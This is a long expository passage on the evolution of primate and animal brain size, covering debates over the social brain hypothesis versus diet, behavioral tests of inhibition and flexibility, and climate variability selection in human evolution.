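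Dunbar (2021), in *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His ‘Number’ Still Counts*, recalls wondering what the same graph would predict for humans. In a version he published in 1993, the fitted line was

log N = 0.093 + 3.389 log R,

where N is average group size, R is the neocortex ratio and the logarithms are to base 10. The human ratio is about 4.1, which gives a group of about 148. The prediction is very sensitive to the ratio. If the human ratio were 10 percent lower, the predicted group would have only about 103 members.

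Dunbar then looked for data on hunter-gatherers, who live in families within bands, bands within communities and communities within tribes. The communities averaged almost exactly 150 people. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because any of these layers could have matched his prediction.

In *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) repeated the calculation with newer data on up to 142 species and methods that account for shared ancestry. The model they consider the best test of Dunbar's idea predicted an average human group of 69, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 292. Their other main models gave estimates from 16 to 109, and one interval extended up to 520. They conclude that no particular number is worth defending.

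The wide intervals make the prediction for humans unreliable, but they do not refute the correlation in other primates. A correlation can hold on average across many species and still be useless for predicting one of them, especially one with a brain as unusual as ours.

### Diet or company

The correlation came into question as data on more species became available. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, Alex DeCasien describes finding two studies with conflicting results that were both presented as support for the social brain hypothesis. One reported that monogamous primates had the largest brains for their body size, and the other reported that species living in groups with several males and several females did. If both results count as support, the hypothesis does not specify very clearly which societies are complex.

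DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared 144 primate species. After accounting for body size and shared ancestry, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, while group size and mating system did not predict brain size. DeCasien offers two explanations, only the first of which relates to unpredictability. The first is that fruit is scattered in time and space and often has a tough skin, so eating it may require more flexibility. The second is that fruit provides more energy, which a large brain needs.

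Powell, Isler and Barton (2017), in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*, analyzed 99 species using two sets of brain measurements. In both, brain size was related to diet, home range size and whether a species is active by day or night, while group size had little apparent effect. But the results differed between the datasets even when the species and the other variables were the same. Powell and colleagues doubt that such correlations can reveal what selected for cognition, and this doubt applies to diet as much as to group size.

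Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019), in *Whatever you want*, show how easily such results change. In one set of their models, the p-value for the number of males in a group ranged from 0.039, which is below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, to 0.78, depending on which other variables they included. The number of females was significant in all of these models, and fruit in the diet was significant in none. A link between fruit and brain size from an earlier study also disappeared when they used a larger dataset.

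Dunbar and Shultz have two main replies to the case for diet. The first is that group size is only a rough measure of social complexity, because it results from animals' ability to manage their relationships. Neocortex size also correlates with more direct signs of social skill, such as the number of regular grooming partners, the use of coalitions and the frequency of deception. The second is that diet is a constraint, not a cause. A monkey needs rich food to support a large brain, but on this view the food doesn't make a larger brain advantageous.

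To support this, they use path analysis, which runs a series of regressions to see which causal diagrams fit the data. In the diagram they favor, danger from predators leads to larger groups, larger groups select for better cognition, and better cognition requires a larger neocortex. Diet then has to supply the energy for the extra brain tissue. The sequence is plausible, but the method relies on correlations among living species, so it would be hard to tell whether larger groups selected for larger brains or larger brains allowed larger groups. Studies of birds in variable habitats have a similar problem.

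In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) argue that the two sides have partly been measuring different things. They reviewed 44 studies of primate brains. Social measures correlated with the neocortex ratio in all 6 relevant analyses, but with relative brain size in only 7 of 15. Leaf-eating was associated with small relative brain size in 6 of 7 analyses. In their view, absolute brain size and the neocortex ratio indicate how much information a brain can process, while relative brain size indicates how hard the brain is to sustain for an animal of that size. They also criticize DeCasien's diet data for disagreeing with other published sources.

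Byrne agrees that the number of neurons matters more for computing power than a brain's size relative to the body. But larger animals usually have larger brains, so absolute brain size can correlate with anything that goes with a large body. Shultz and Dunbar also acknowledge that many of the 44 studies share data and that researchers may not have reported some negative results.

*Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) used a model in which brain size can take millions of years to catch up with a new way of life. In 128 primate species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size that remained after accounting for body size. Leaf-eating lineages tended toward smaller brains. For species that did not specialize in leaves, moving from solitary ranges to groups in which both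 sexes have several mates predicted a threefold increase in brain size, but only over the whole 73 million years of the family tree. The model places a move of this kind early in the history of monkeys and apes, after their ancestors split from the tarsiers.

Doubling group size predicted a brain 2.7 percent smaller over the same 73 million years, apparently because of lemurs and their relatives. These results give Dunbar and Shultz some support on both points. Group size was a poor guide to the effects of social life, and Grabowski and colleagues think that leaf-eaters may have smaller brains because they need larger guts. But mating system is not a very stable measure either. Among monkeys and apes, a move to single-male harems favored larger or smaller brains depending on whether the model also included diet.

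Newer studies have not settled the matter. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) finds that primates' bodies tended to grow before their brains did. In monkeys and apes, the brain then grew larger than expected for the new body size. The paper links this extra growth to social skills, but the timing of the growth does not show what the added tissue was for. By contrast, *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) cites an analysis of 29 scans from five primate species in which daily travel distance had about ten times as much influence on whole-brain size as group size did. It recommends comparing particular brain regions with particular cognitive skills because whole-brain size is too crude a measure.

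### Evidence from other animals

Dunbar and Shultz expect brain size to rise steadily with group size only in monkeys and apes. In other mammals and in birds, they find instead that species that form pair bonds have larger brains than those with several mates. Monogamous hoofed mammals have relatively large brains even though the males do not help raise the young, so the important factor may be coordination between partners rather than parental care.

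Among birds, species that pair for life have larger brains than those that find a new mate every year. This seems to count against the idea that unpredictable companions drive the evolution of larger brains, because a partner of ten years should be easier to predict than a new one. Long-term partners may coordinate more closely, but then the demand comes from coordination rather than unpredictability. In primates, by contrast, Shultz and Dunbar found that the behaviors typical of pair-bonded and cooperatively breeding species went with smaller brains in absolute terms, and concluded that pair bonds may be less demanding for primates.

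Evidence from carnivores gives the hypothesis little support. An earlier link between social life and brain size disappeared when researchers left out the dog family, and bears and weasels have relatively large brains although most live alone. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* (2012), which discusses that earlier work, also found no relationship between social life and overall brain size, but it did find that social species had a larger cerebrum (which includes the neocortex) for their size. *Why big brains?* (2021) found that ecological variables predicted brain size in carnivores, while both ecological variables and two measures of social life predicted it in primates.

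*Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (2025) supports the social hypothesis by comparing wild fish of the same species. This avoids many of the differences between species, but growing up in a group may enlarge a fish's brain without any evolutionary change. The study of octopuses and their relatives mentioned earlier is evidence against the social hypothesis.

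### Complex groups can be predictable

The social hypothesis could be an example of the claim about unpredictability or a rival to it, depending partly on what "environment" means. If the word covers only habitat and food, the two are rivals. Tomasello includes other animals, so for him social life could be the most important source of unpredictability. But complex groups are not necessarily unpredictable.

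A species might evolve a larger brain to keep track of more group members even if their behavior is easy to predict. Five animals form 10 pairs, while fifty form 1,225, so an animal in the larger group has far more relationships to remember. Suppose that the higher-ranking member of any pair in that group wins 99 percent of their disputes. An animal that has learned the ranking then has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about who will win. The group of five would be harder to predict if the higher-ranking animal won just 60 percent of the time, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty, almost as much as a coin toss.

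Living in a group also reduces uncertainty. One animal's alarm call can warn all the others about a predator, even if they don't know who made it. Young animals can copy what their elders eat instead of finding out for themselves what is edible, as Humphrey's chimpanzees do with termites. Simple rules, such as giving way to anyone larger, may also be enough to deal with companions.

Hahn and colleagues suggest that social life rewards careful tracking of others when the same individuals meet repeatedly, behave differently from one another and have conflicting interests. In one species of paper wasp, queens share nests, compete and recognize one another's faces, while queens of a closely related species nest alone and lack this ability. By contrast, woodpeckers that live in large, stable, cooperative groups have smaller brains than other woodpeckers. Australian magpies from larger groups did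 better in learning tests, but this was not true of pied babblers, which live in cooperative groups of relatives.

African mole-rats are a useful test because they live in similar ways underground but range from solitary species to ones that form colonies in which most members help others breed. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains* (2018) found that solitary species tended to have larger brains and more neurons in the forebrain, and that neocortex ratios tended to be lower in larger groups. It suggests that group living favors larger brains only when members compete in ways that affect their own reproduction. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* (2026) describes a similar possibility in ants. Workers in a large colony specialize, so each may have less to think about, and sterile workers do not compete to reproduce. The evidence is mixed, because workers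 in some ant species with larger colonies have relatively larger brains.

These cases suggest that conflicting interests matter more than the number of companions. That fits fairly well with Tomasello's emphasis on competition among group mates. But none of the comparisons measures how well one animal can predict another, and conflict could favor better memory or more self-restraint even among predictable rivals.

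Groups that regularly split and rejoin, like those of chimpanzees, seem a better place to look for effects of unpredictability, because an animal often doesn't know whom it will meet next. Some primates and crows that live this way do well on tests of impulse control and flexibility. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* (2025) warns that the demands of living in such groups may be different from those of stable groups, but no greater. In despotic macaque species, rank settles most disputes, so the outcome should be easier to predict than in tolerant species. Yet *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (2025) found that the two kinds were about equally good at working out what others know or perceive.

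Even where social life is unpredictable, it may not require a new form of control. Byrne argues that good perception, a good memory and fast learning can account for most social skill in animals. The monkey that screamed for his mother may once have screamed in real distress and ended up alone with the food. He could then have learned to repeat the scream without imagining what she believed.

Great apes seem able to represent what others know or want, as do some crows and parrots. But no great ape lives in groups as large as those of some monkeys, and crows and parrots do not form especially large long-term groups either. Living in groups that split and rejoin does not explain the pattern well, because spider monkeys live that way but have shown no sign of this ability, while gorillas usually live in cohesive groups and have it. Byrne thinks apes stand out more for their technical skill,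 such as learning to process food in several steps using both hands.

This is a problem for the idea that bigger or looser groups produced the apes' new abilities. It is less of a problem for Tomasello, who attributes those abilities to fierce competition over clumps of ripe fruit, because group size does not measure that competition. To test his explanation, researchers would need to compare how often apes and monkeys lose food to rivals, and how well they could have predicted those losses.

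## Behavioral tests of executive control

Biologists can also measure an animal's control of its own behavior more directly, by giving it a problem it can solve only by holding back a tempting response or giving up an old habit. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* (Loyant, Collins and Joly, 2025) reviews 143 papers that use such problems, on animals ranging from insects to apes.

### What the tasks measure

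The most common test is the cylinder task. An animal first learns to take food out of an opaque tube through its open ends. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, so the animal can see the food and is tempted to reach straight for it. The animal passes a trial if it goes to an open end first and fails if it bumps into the wall.

The A-not-B task is the animal version of the test in which infants search for a toy under the wrong cloth. The experimenter hides food under cup A several times, then moves it to cup B while the animal watches. An animal that goes back to cup A has failed to hold back a response that used to work.

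These two tasks are meant to measure inhibition, while the usual test of cognitive flexibility is reversal learning. The animal learns, for example, that a blue lid hides food and an orange one does not. Once it reliably chooses blue, the experimenter moves the food under the orange lid and counts how many trials the animal needs to choose orange just as reliably. It has to stop choosing blue and learn that orange now hides food, so a fast learner may do well even if its inhibition is poor.

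Animals can fail these tasks for reasons that have little to do with executive control. Pheasants with experience of transparent surfaces do better on the cylinder task, so a bird that pecks at the wall may be failing because it doesn't understand transparent walls. The A-not-B task also requires the animal to follow a human hand. Jelbert and colleagues trained some New Caledonian crows to track food that a person moved, and others on a different task that required inhibition. The crows trained to track food were more likely than the others to pass the A-not-B task, and did about as well as nonhuman primates.

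How much inhibition an animal appears to have also depends on the difficulty of the task. Great apes score close to the maximum on the cylinder and A-not-B tasks, but Loyant and colleagues put their average at only 24 percent on a task with two swing doors. Food sits behind one door, and pushing that door knocks the food out of reach, so the animal has to open the other door and reach around. None of the three monkey species that researchers have tested on this task succeeded.

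If all these tasks measured a single ability, individuals that did well on one should tend to do well on the rest. Several studies of dogs found no such tendency, and neither did a study of pheasants that used two barrier detour tasks. One reason may be that the scores are unreliable. When researchers retested wild New Zealand robins on the cylinder task within a year, the birds that did well the first time did not consistently do well the second time. Loyant and colleagues recommend giving each animal several tasks and repeating them.

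### Flexible behavior and complex cognition

Even a reliable score does not show what mechanism produced the behavior. In *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017) examine the common assumption that flexible behavior is a sign of complex cognition, such as planning or monitoring one's own thinking. They call behavior flexible only if experience can change the rules that govern it. A male fruit fly that begins the same courtship routine whenever he smells a receptive female is responding to his surroundings, but his behavior is not flexible in this sense.

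More than one mechanism could usually explain a flexible behavior. Chimpanzees, for example, are good at predicting what other chimpanzees will do. They may understand what the others want and believe, or they may have learned which movements tend to come before which actions. Many researchers accept the simpler explanation unless an experiment rules it out. Mikhalevich and colleagues think this standard is too strict, because someone can nearly always invent a simpler explanation afterwards. They add that a simple mechanism might explain the results of one experiment but be unable to do everything else a more complex one does for the animal in the wild.

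Mikhalevich and colleagues propose judging behavior together with the animal's brain and the environment in which it evolved. For instance, bumblebees can reverse a learned preference, while honeybees apparently cannot. Bumblebees also have relatively larger mushroom bodies, a part of the insect brain involved in learning, and they come from regions where flowers are more patchily distributed. Mikhalevich and colleagues think this combination is stronger evidence of complex cognition than the behavior alone.

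Treating a varied environment as evidence of complex cognition may be a good way to work out what bumblebees can do, but it is a poor way to find out why they evolved to do it. Researchers who use this method will tend to find complex cognition in varied environments whether or not one causes the other. In reply to a similar worry, Mikhalevich and colleagues say that their initial evidence came from experiments run under rules that favored simple explanations. That helps only if later researchers also judge an animal's abilities without considering where it lives. Mikhalevich and colleagues also define a varied environment by how many cues matter to the animal's survival and reproduction, which is closer to complexity than to unpredictability.

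### Comparisons across species

In the best-known comparison of species, Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) reported results from the cylinder and A-not-B tasks for 567 animals of 36 species. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of a species' scores. Among primates, species that ate more kinds of food did better, while group size was a poor predictor. A broad diet might be useful when particular foods are likely to run out, but the number of foods a species eats does not measure how often they run out or how well the animal can foresee it.

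In *The comparative science of “self-control”*, the psychologist Michael Beran welcomes the size of this dataset but objects to calling the results evidence about self-control. He defines self-control as accepting a drawback, such as a delay, to get the better of two rewards. An animal that reaches for the wall of a transparent tube would give up nothing by going to the end instead.

It is unclear how far the link with brain volume extends beyond primates. In the A-not-B task, it held among monkeys and apes but not among other mammals. The five Asian elephants averaged 0, although elephants have the largest brains of any land animal. The study also included few birds. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, all three species did about as well on the cylinder task as great apes. The ravens were right every time, even though a raven's brain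 weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports good cylinder scores in a much smaller songbird. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a larger reward but seem to do poorly on the cylinder, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* considers whether the task is a poor test for them.

How often groups split and rejoin may be a better measure of the social demands on executive control than group size. In 2008 Federica Amici and colleagues gave five inhibition tasks to chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans, spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques. Species whose groups often split and rejoin tended to show better inhibition. This is some of the more direct support for the idea that unpredictable changes in companions favor executive control. But the study covered only seven species,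 several of them closely related. Scattered fruit could also explain the result, because it may both cause groups to split up and require animals to pass over nearby food for something better farther away.

MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, compared six lemur species whose groups average from 3 to nearly 16 members. Lemurs are useful here because species that live in larger groups do not have larger brains, which makes the effects of group size and brain size easier to separate. In one task, a lemur could steal food from either of two people, only one of whom could see it. The lemurs chose the person who could not see them 68 percent of the time when that person's back was turned, but 51 percent of the time, no better than chance, when the only clue was whether a headband covered the person's eyes or mouth.

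Species that live in larger groups did better at stealing food. Scores were about 1.65 percentage points higher for each additional group member, a difference of 21 points between the smallest and largest groups. The result depends heavily on ring-tailed lemurs, which live in the largest groups and scored highest. Without them, the relationship remained clear only when one of the people had turned away.

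The same species also took the cylinder test. Neither group size nor brain size predicted their scores, and individuals that were good at stealing food did no better than others with the cylinder. Living in larger groups may therefore have improved a particular social skill without changing inhibition. The cylinder scores partly reflected learning, since the lemurs were right 45 percent of the time in the first half of the test and 65 percent in the second. Ruffed lemurs scored lowest at stealing food but highest with the cylinder. They eat a lot of fruit, and their small groups sometimes split and rejoin, which fits Amici's result. However, the overall differences between species on the cylinder test could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

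Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, argue that such results conflict because the tasks measure different things. They reanalyzed Amici's data with factor analysis, which groups tasks that the same species tend to do well on. The A-not-B task grouped with a test of waiting for a larger reward. The swing doors and two other tasks that involve getting around obstacles formed a second group, which Dunbar and Shultz consider tests of physical understanding rather than inhibition.

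Dunbar and Shultz then examined which aspects of a species' life were associated with each kind of score. In MacLean's primate data, higher A-not-B scores were associated with larger groups and longer daily journeys, while cylinder scores were more closely associated with the share of fruit in the diet. Dunbar and Shultz conclude, in line with the social brain hypothesis, that inhibition evolved to keep groups together, which is harder on long journeys. The 2014 study had found group size to be a poor predictor in overlapping data, so the conclusion depends a good deal on the method. Dunbar and Shultz did not correct for shared ancestry because earlier analyses had suggested that it made little difference. They also treat daily journey length as a sign of social demands, although animals travel to find food.

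If Dunbar and Shultz are right about the tasks, the evidence links inhibition to coordination more than to unpredictability. The link between the cylinder task and fruit could be a sign that unpredictable food matters, but they do not regard that task as a test of inhibition.

### Populations in less predictable habitats

Differences in body, diet and social life complicate any comparison between species. Bond and colleagues tested three members of the crow family on repeated reversals. The species with the most complex social life was the most flexible, rather than the one with the most varied diet and habits, but the three species also differ in many other ways. Tebbich and Teschke (2014), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, reduced this problem by comparing two populations of woodpecker finches on the same Galápagos island.

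One population lives in a cloud forest about 500 meters above sea level, where insects are plentiful all year. The other lives about 15 kilometers away in a dry zone near the coast. Insects are scarcer there, especially in the dry season, and the start of the rains varies widely from year to year. El Niño also brings irregular floods and droughts. The two habitats therefore differ in unpredictability as well as seasonality, a contrast that most studies of brain size lack.

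Tebbich and Teschke gave 16 finches, eight from the dry zone and eight from the forest, a reversal task with food under an orange or a blue lid. Both groups learned the first color equally fast. When the food moved to the other color, the dry-zone birds needed significantly fewer trials to switch (p = 0.02), as the hypothesis predicts. This result comes from only eight dry-zone birds and six forest birds.

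The other tests gave mixed results. Three of eight dry-zone birds and five of ten forest birds opened a box with a hinged lid, which is no real difference. Dry-zone birds were quicker to approach and touch a toy car, but hesitated longer to feed next to an unfamiliar loudspeaker. Tebbich and Teschke had expected dry-zone birds to be less afraid of new things, and suggest that they may have hesitated because predators are more dangerous there. The dry zone is poorer in food as well as less predictable, so scarcity alone might favor birds that switch quickly.

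Finches from both zones are fast compared with other birds. *Behavioral flexibility and problem solving in an invasive bird* reports that three species of Darwin's finches needed 76 to 95 trials on average to reverse a color preference, while pigeons, mynas and several jays and their relatives needed 142 to 380. The ancestor of Darwin's finches may already have been unusually flexible when it reached the islands. If so, the islands' unpredictable climate would explain only part of the finches' flexibility.

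Studies of chickadees, small North American birds that store food for the winter, help to separate the effects of a harsh habitat from those of an unpredictable one. Tebbich and Teschke cite research in which black-capped chickadees from higher latitudes had better spatial memory and solved problems faster than those from lower latitudes. Vladimir Pravosudov and colleagues have also studied mountain chickadees in California's Sierra Nevada. At high elevations, winters are long and snowy every year, so birds reliably need their stores. These birds have better spatial memory than birds from lower down but do worse at reversal learning, so a predictably harsh habitat can favor one cognitive ability and weaken another. A strong memory of where food used to be may interfere with learning where it is now.

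None of this shows whether the populations differ genetically. Wild finches grow up in different conditions, and that alone could change how they behave. Loyant and colleagues describe an experiment in which pheasants reared in spatially unpredictable surroundings later showed better inhibition than pheasants reared in predictable ones. Tebbich and Teschke mention that cichlid fish whose food ration changed early in life later did better on a visual learning task than fish on a constant ration. Because the experimenters controlled the conditions, these studies are stronger evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of wild populations, but they concern development within one lifetime. To find out whether the finches evolved to be more flexible, researchers would have to raise chicks from both zones in the same conditions, as Roth and colleagues did with black-capped chickadees. The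 difference in problem-solving remained in those birds, which suggests that it was partly genetic.

### Frequent change and unreliable rewards

A reversal score counts the trials a bird needed but doesn't show why it needed that many. *Risk-sensitive learning is a winning strategy for leading an urban invasion* (Breen and Deffner, 2024) reanalyzed data on great-tailed grackles to find out why. The species has spread from Central America across much of the United States in about 150 years, mostly by settling in towns, and males usually arrive first. The data cover 32 males and 17 females from places where grackles began breeding around 1951, 1996 and 2004.

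Each bird chose between two tubes of different colors, one of which contained food, until it had made 17 of its last 20 choices correctly. Males needed 35 trials on average and females 36. After the food moved to the other color, males needed 67 trials and females 81. Breen and Deffner had expected a larger difference between the sexes in the newest population, but found no clear differences between populations.

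They explained the sex difference with a model of learning that has two steps. First, the bird updates its attraction *A* to the tube it has just tried:

new *A* = (1 − φ) × old *A* + φ × payoff.

The updating rate φ determines how much the latest result counts. Suppose the payoff is 1 for food and 0 for none, and the bird's attraction to the dark tube is 0.8. If the tube is empty, a bird with φ = 0.1 lowers its attraction to 0.72, while a bird with φ = 0.5 lowers it to 0.4.

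Second, the bird chooses between the tubes. The probability that it chooses the dark one is

e^(λ*A*dark) / (e^(λ*A*dark) + e^(λ*A*light)),

where λ determines how strictly it follows its attractions. If these are 0.8 for dark and 0.2 for light, a bird with λ = 2 chooses dark 77 percent of the time and one with λ = 5 does so 95 percent of the time. The first bird will usually take longer to get 17 out of 20 right, even though both have learned exactly the same thing about the tubes.

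The sexes differed mainly in λ, which was higher in males during the reversal. Males and females updated their attractions at about the same rate. Males reached the criterion sooner because they chose more consistently, not because they noticed the change sooner. Breen and Deffner therefore doubt that reversal speed measures flexibility, a term they would prefer to drop.

They also simulated 10,000 birds that followed only these two steps. The simulated males took 71 trials on average to complete the reversal and the females 91, fairly close to the real birds' results. The model has no step for imagining an action before taking it or checking a decision afterwards. A grackle may do both, but it can pass a reversal test without them, so passing cannot show that an animal has the executive level Tomasello attributes to mammals.

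Breen and Deffner then simulated evolution in populations of 300 learners over 7,000 generations. They varied how often the best choice changed and, separately, how often it failed to pay off. If the best choice rarely changes but often fails to pay off, an empty tube is probably bad luck. In those conditions, selection favored low φ and high λ, so learners averaged over many experiences and mostly stuck with the option that had done best. If the best choice changes often but pays off reliably, one empty tube is good evidence that the best choice has changed, and faster updating is better.

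Frequent change favors faster learning and unreliable rewards favor slower learning, although both make the world harder to predict. In a similar result, fruit flies were more likely to evolve learning when the best choice was less fixed, and less likely to when cues were less reliable. A habitat's overall unpredictability is therefore a poor guide to whether its animals should switch choices quickly.

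Breen and Deffner suggest that towns combine stable food supplies with frequent random disturbances and so should favor the males' learning style. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often food sources in towns change or fail. The sex difference could also have another cause, such as the grackles' mating system, in which males defend territories and attract several females.

### Group size within a species

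Australian magpies, which live in stable groups and defend territories together, can be used to study social life without comparing species. In 2018 Ashton and colleagues reported testing 56 wild magpies from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds around Perth. Each bird took tests of inhibition, associative learning, reversal learning and spatial memory. Unlike the dogs and pheasants, magpies that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Birds from larger groups also did better overall.

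*An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis*, by the same research team, reports that food intake, body size, fear of new things and time spent on the tasks did not explain the link between group size and test scores. The link appeared early in life, and females with better scores reproduced more successfully. If their offspring inherit some of that ability, natural selection could improve it over generations. But a good territory might also help a female both raise more chicks and live in a large group.

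Smulders (2018), in *Smarter through group living?*, points out that the study examines whether group living trains a magpie to be smarter, not whether it selects for smarter magpies. Group living could do the first without doing the second. Smulders also questions whether the factor common to the four tests is cognitive, because a more motivated bird might do better on all four.

Later studies have looked at interactions within groups. In *Aggressive interactions influence cognitive performance in Western Australian magpies* (2024), birds that were often the target of aggression did better at associative learning, while those that often started it tended to do worse. This may be because birds that are attacked often have more need to learn which calls and postures come before an attack. If so, this would be an example of unpredictable companions favoring learning, provided that the companions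 also give usable cues. But birds that had aggressive encounters with more members of their group did worse, so having more opponents does not seem to help.

*Social Interactions Are Related to Cognitive Development in Western Australian Magpie Fledglings* (2025) finds a link between social life and cognition in young birds too, and *Group size affects spontaneous quantity discrimination performance in wild Western Australian magpies* (2025) finds that group size also affects how well magpies tell larger quantities from smaller ones. However, *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine* finds no link between magpies' test scores and how often they interact with other groups or other species. Outsiders are probably no easier to predict than group mates, so if unpredictability were the main influence, interactions with outsiders might be expected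 to matter too.

Spotted hyenas show a similar effect of group size. When Johnson-Ulrich and Holekamp tested more than 60 wild hyenas with the cylinder, those from larger groups did better. Within larger groups, low-ranking hyenas seemed to do better than high-ranking ones. A low-ranking hyena often has to wait while others eat, which gives it practice in holding back. It would get this practice even if it knew exactly which hyenas would push it aside and when, so the result fits a need for restraint at least as well as a need to cope with uncertainty.

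### Where test scores and brain size disagree

Studies of variable habitats mostly use relative brain size, whereas absolute brain volume best predicted scores in the 2014 comparison. The choice of measure matters for animals like the raven, whose brain is large for its body but much smaller than an ape's. The raven's perfect score on the cylinder task fits the relative measure better. Neither measure explained the lemurs' scores, so species may evolve cognitive differences without any obvious change in overall brain size.

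When test results don't match brain size, the test may also be flawed. In *The lemur baseline*, lemurs, despite their smaller brains, did as well as monkeys and better than apes on tasks meant to measure theory of mind (the understanding of what others know or want). Lemurs probably don't understand others better than chimpanzees do, so the tasks may be measuring something else, such as attention to human experimenters.

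The animals in these studies differ in their ability to hold back a response or in how quickly they replace one, and some of these differences correlate with habitat or social life. Testing Tomasello's theory also requires evidence on whether animals have a further level of control, in which they compare actions before choosing or monitor their own decisions. Great apes score close to the maximum on the cylinder and A-not-B tasks, so neither task could detect this further control in apes even if they have it.

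## Climate, foraging and the human fossil record

Fossils, stone tools and sediments partly record when human ancestors' abilities evolved and what the world was like at the time, which tests on living animals can't show. Brain size tripled between the australopiths, apes that walked upright, and modern humans. Stone tools changed several times over the same period, and sediments from lakes and seabeds preserve traces of the climate.

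### Variability selection

Until the 1990s, most textbooks linked human origins to the savanna. In their account, Africa became cooler and drier, grassland spread, and open country favored upright walking, toolmaking, meat eating and larger brains. Rival accounts gave the same role to woodland or to the cold of the ice ages. All these accounts predict that hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) lived mainly in one kind of habitat and had traits suited to it.

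Richard Potts recalls in *Climate and human evolution*, an interview with Climate.gov, that he believed in the savanna hypothesis until he worked at Olorgesailie, in southern Kenya, in the mid-1980s. The sediments there cover about a million years. His alternative, variability selection, holds that habitats kept replacing one another and that selection favored hominins that could cope with many of them. According to his *Environmental Hypotheses of Hominin Evolution* (1998), this predicts that hominins at a single site persisted through very different habitats, and that new abilities appeared when the environment fluctuated most and were useful in many settings.

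Potts distinguishes variability selection from adaptation to the seasons. Every generation on a savanna lives through wet and dry months, so selection can fit a species to that pattern. Variability selection concerns changes over thousands of years or more, such as a lake giving way to a dry plain. A hominin born in the middle of a long wet phase might notice no change. The environment could therefore be hard to predict across generations but fairly steady within a lifetime, and David Stephens argues that selection favors learning under these conditions.

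Much of the evidence for these fluctuations comes from the shells of tiny sea creatures. Growing ice sheets lock up water containing the lighter form of oxygen, so shells formed in the remaining seawater contain more of the heavier form. Colder water has the same effect. According to Potts, the proportion of heavier oxygen varied by 0.3 to 0.8 parts per thousand within any million years until 5 or 6 million years ago, and the range has grown since. In the past 700,000 years, single swings have reached 1.5 parts per thousand or more, which is larger than the total change in the average since before the australopiths. The same record can therefore support a cooling hypothesis, based on the change in the average, or a variability hypothesis, based on the size of the swings.

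A swing in climate does not necessarily change what selection favors because, as Potts acknowledges, a population can move with its preferred habitat and avoid most of the change. The hypothesis also fits some human traits better than others. Sites older than 2.5 million years range from forest to open savanna, but soils in central Kenya suggest that a mixture of trees and grass lasted there for about 15 million years. Walking upright may therefore have evolved more in response to variety across the landscape than to change over time.

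### When a changing climate favors versatility

Selection acts in every generation, so it is not obvious how changes thousands of years apart could favor versatility. Suppose half a population carries a gene for versatility and the other half a gene that suits the present habitat, and that the specialists leave 1 percent more offspring per generation while the habitat lasts. If a generation takes 25 years, a stable phase of 1,000 years lowers the versatile share from 50 to 40 percent. A stable phase of 20,000 years lowers it to 0.03 percent, which leaves only three or four carriers in a population of 10,000 to benefit when the habitat changes.

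Variability selection is therefore most plausible if change comes quickly, if versatility has almost no drawback in stable times, or if specialists die out locally and versatile groups from elsewhere replace them.

The archaeologist Matt Grove has built several models of how hominins would have responded to past climates, in which he distinguishes a change in the average climate from a change in how much it varies. A simple calculation shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a lineage does best at temperature *m* and tolerates a range around it of breadth *s*. Let its success at temperature *x* be

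(1/*s*) × e^(−(*x* − *m*)²/2*s*²).

Dividing by *s* means that a lineage with a wide tolerance is less successful at its ideal temperature than a specialist is at its own. If the temperature averages *m* but varies from one generation to the next with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, long-run success is about 0.14 for a lineage with a breadth of 1, 0.30 for a breadth of 2 and 0.22 for a breadth of 4. Long-run success is highest when the breadth equals the standard deviation of the temperature.

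By contrast, if a steady warming trend is slow enough, selection can keep raising *m*, and the lineage stays a specialist. Greater tolerance helps only with the part of the warming that the rise in *m* can't match.

Grove has also pointed out that human evolution seems to contradict the standard expectation in ecology that changeable environments favor fast breeders. Human ancestors evolved larger brains and bodies, which normally go with slower breeding, while their environment became more variable. Grove draws on Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis to argue that slow breeders can't adapt genetically as fast as their surroundings change, so they rely on flexible behavior, which in humans increasingly took the form of tools and other material culture.

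This is a reasonable account of why flexibility would be useful to a slow breeder. But sweating or a gut that can handle many foods would also widen *s* in these models, so a wide tolerance need not come from a better mind.

### The change in tools at Olorgesailie

The most detailed evidence for variability selection comes from Olorgesailie, the basin where Potts first thought of it. People there made Acheulean tools, mainly large handaxes, for about 700,000 years. By 320,000 years ago, they were making Middle Stone Age tools, which were smaller and more varied and included points that may have tipped projectiles. Acheulean toolmakers carried stone no more than 5 kilometers. Their successors used obsidian, a volcanic glass, from sources 25 to 95 kilometers away in several directions, and also worked with pigments.

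Potts, Behrensmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *Environmental dynamics during the onset of the Middle Stone Age*, found that the later sites coincided with a different set of animals, more active faulting and stronger swings between wet and dry. But erosion has removed the sediments at Olorgesailie from between 500,000 and 320,000 years ago, when the tools changed. *Increased ecological resource variability during a critical transition in hominin evolution* (Potts, Dommain and colleagues, 2020) uses a 139-meter core drilled in the Koora basin, about 24 kilometers to the south, to fill this gap.

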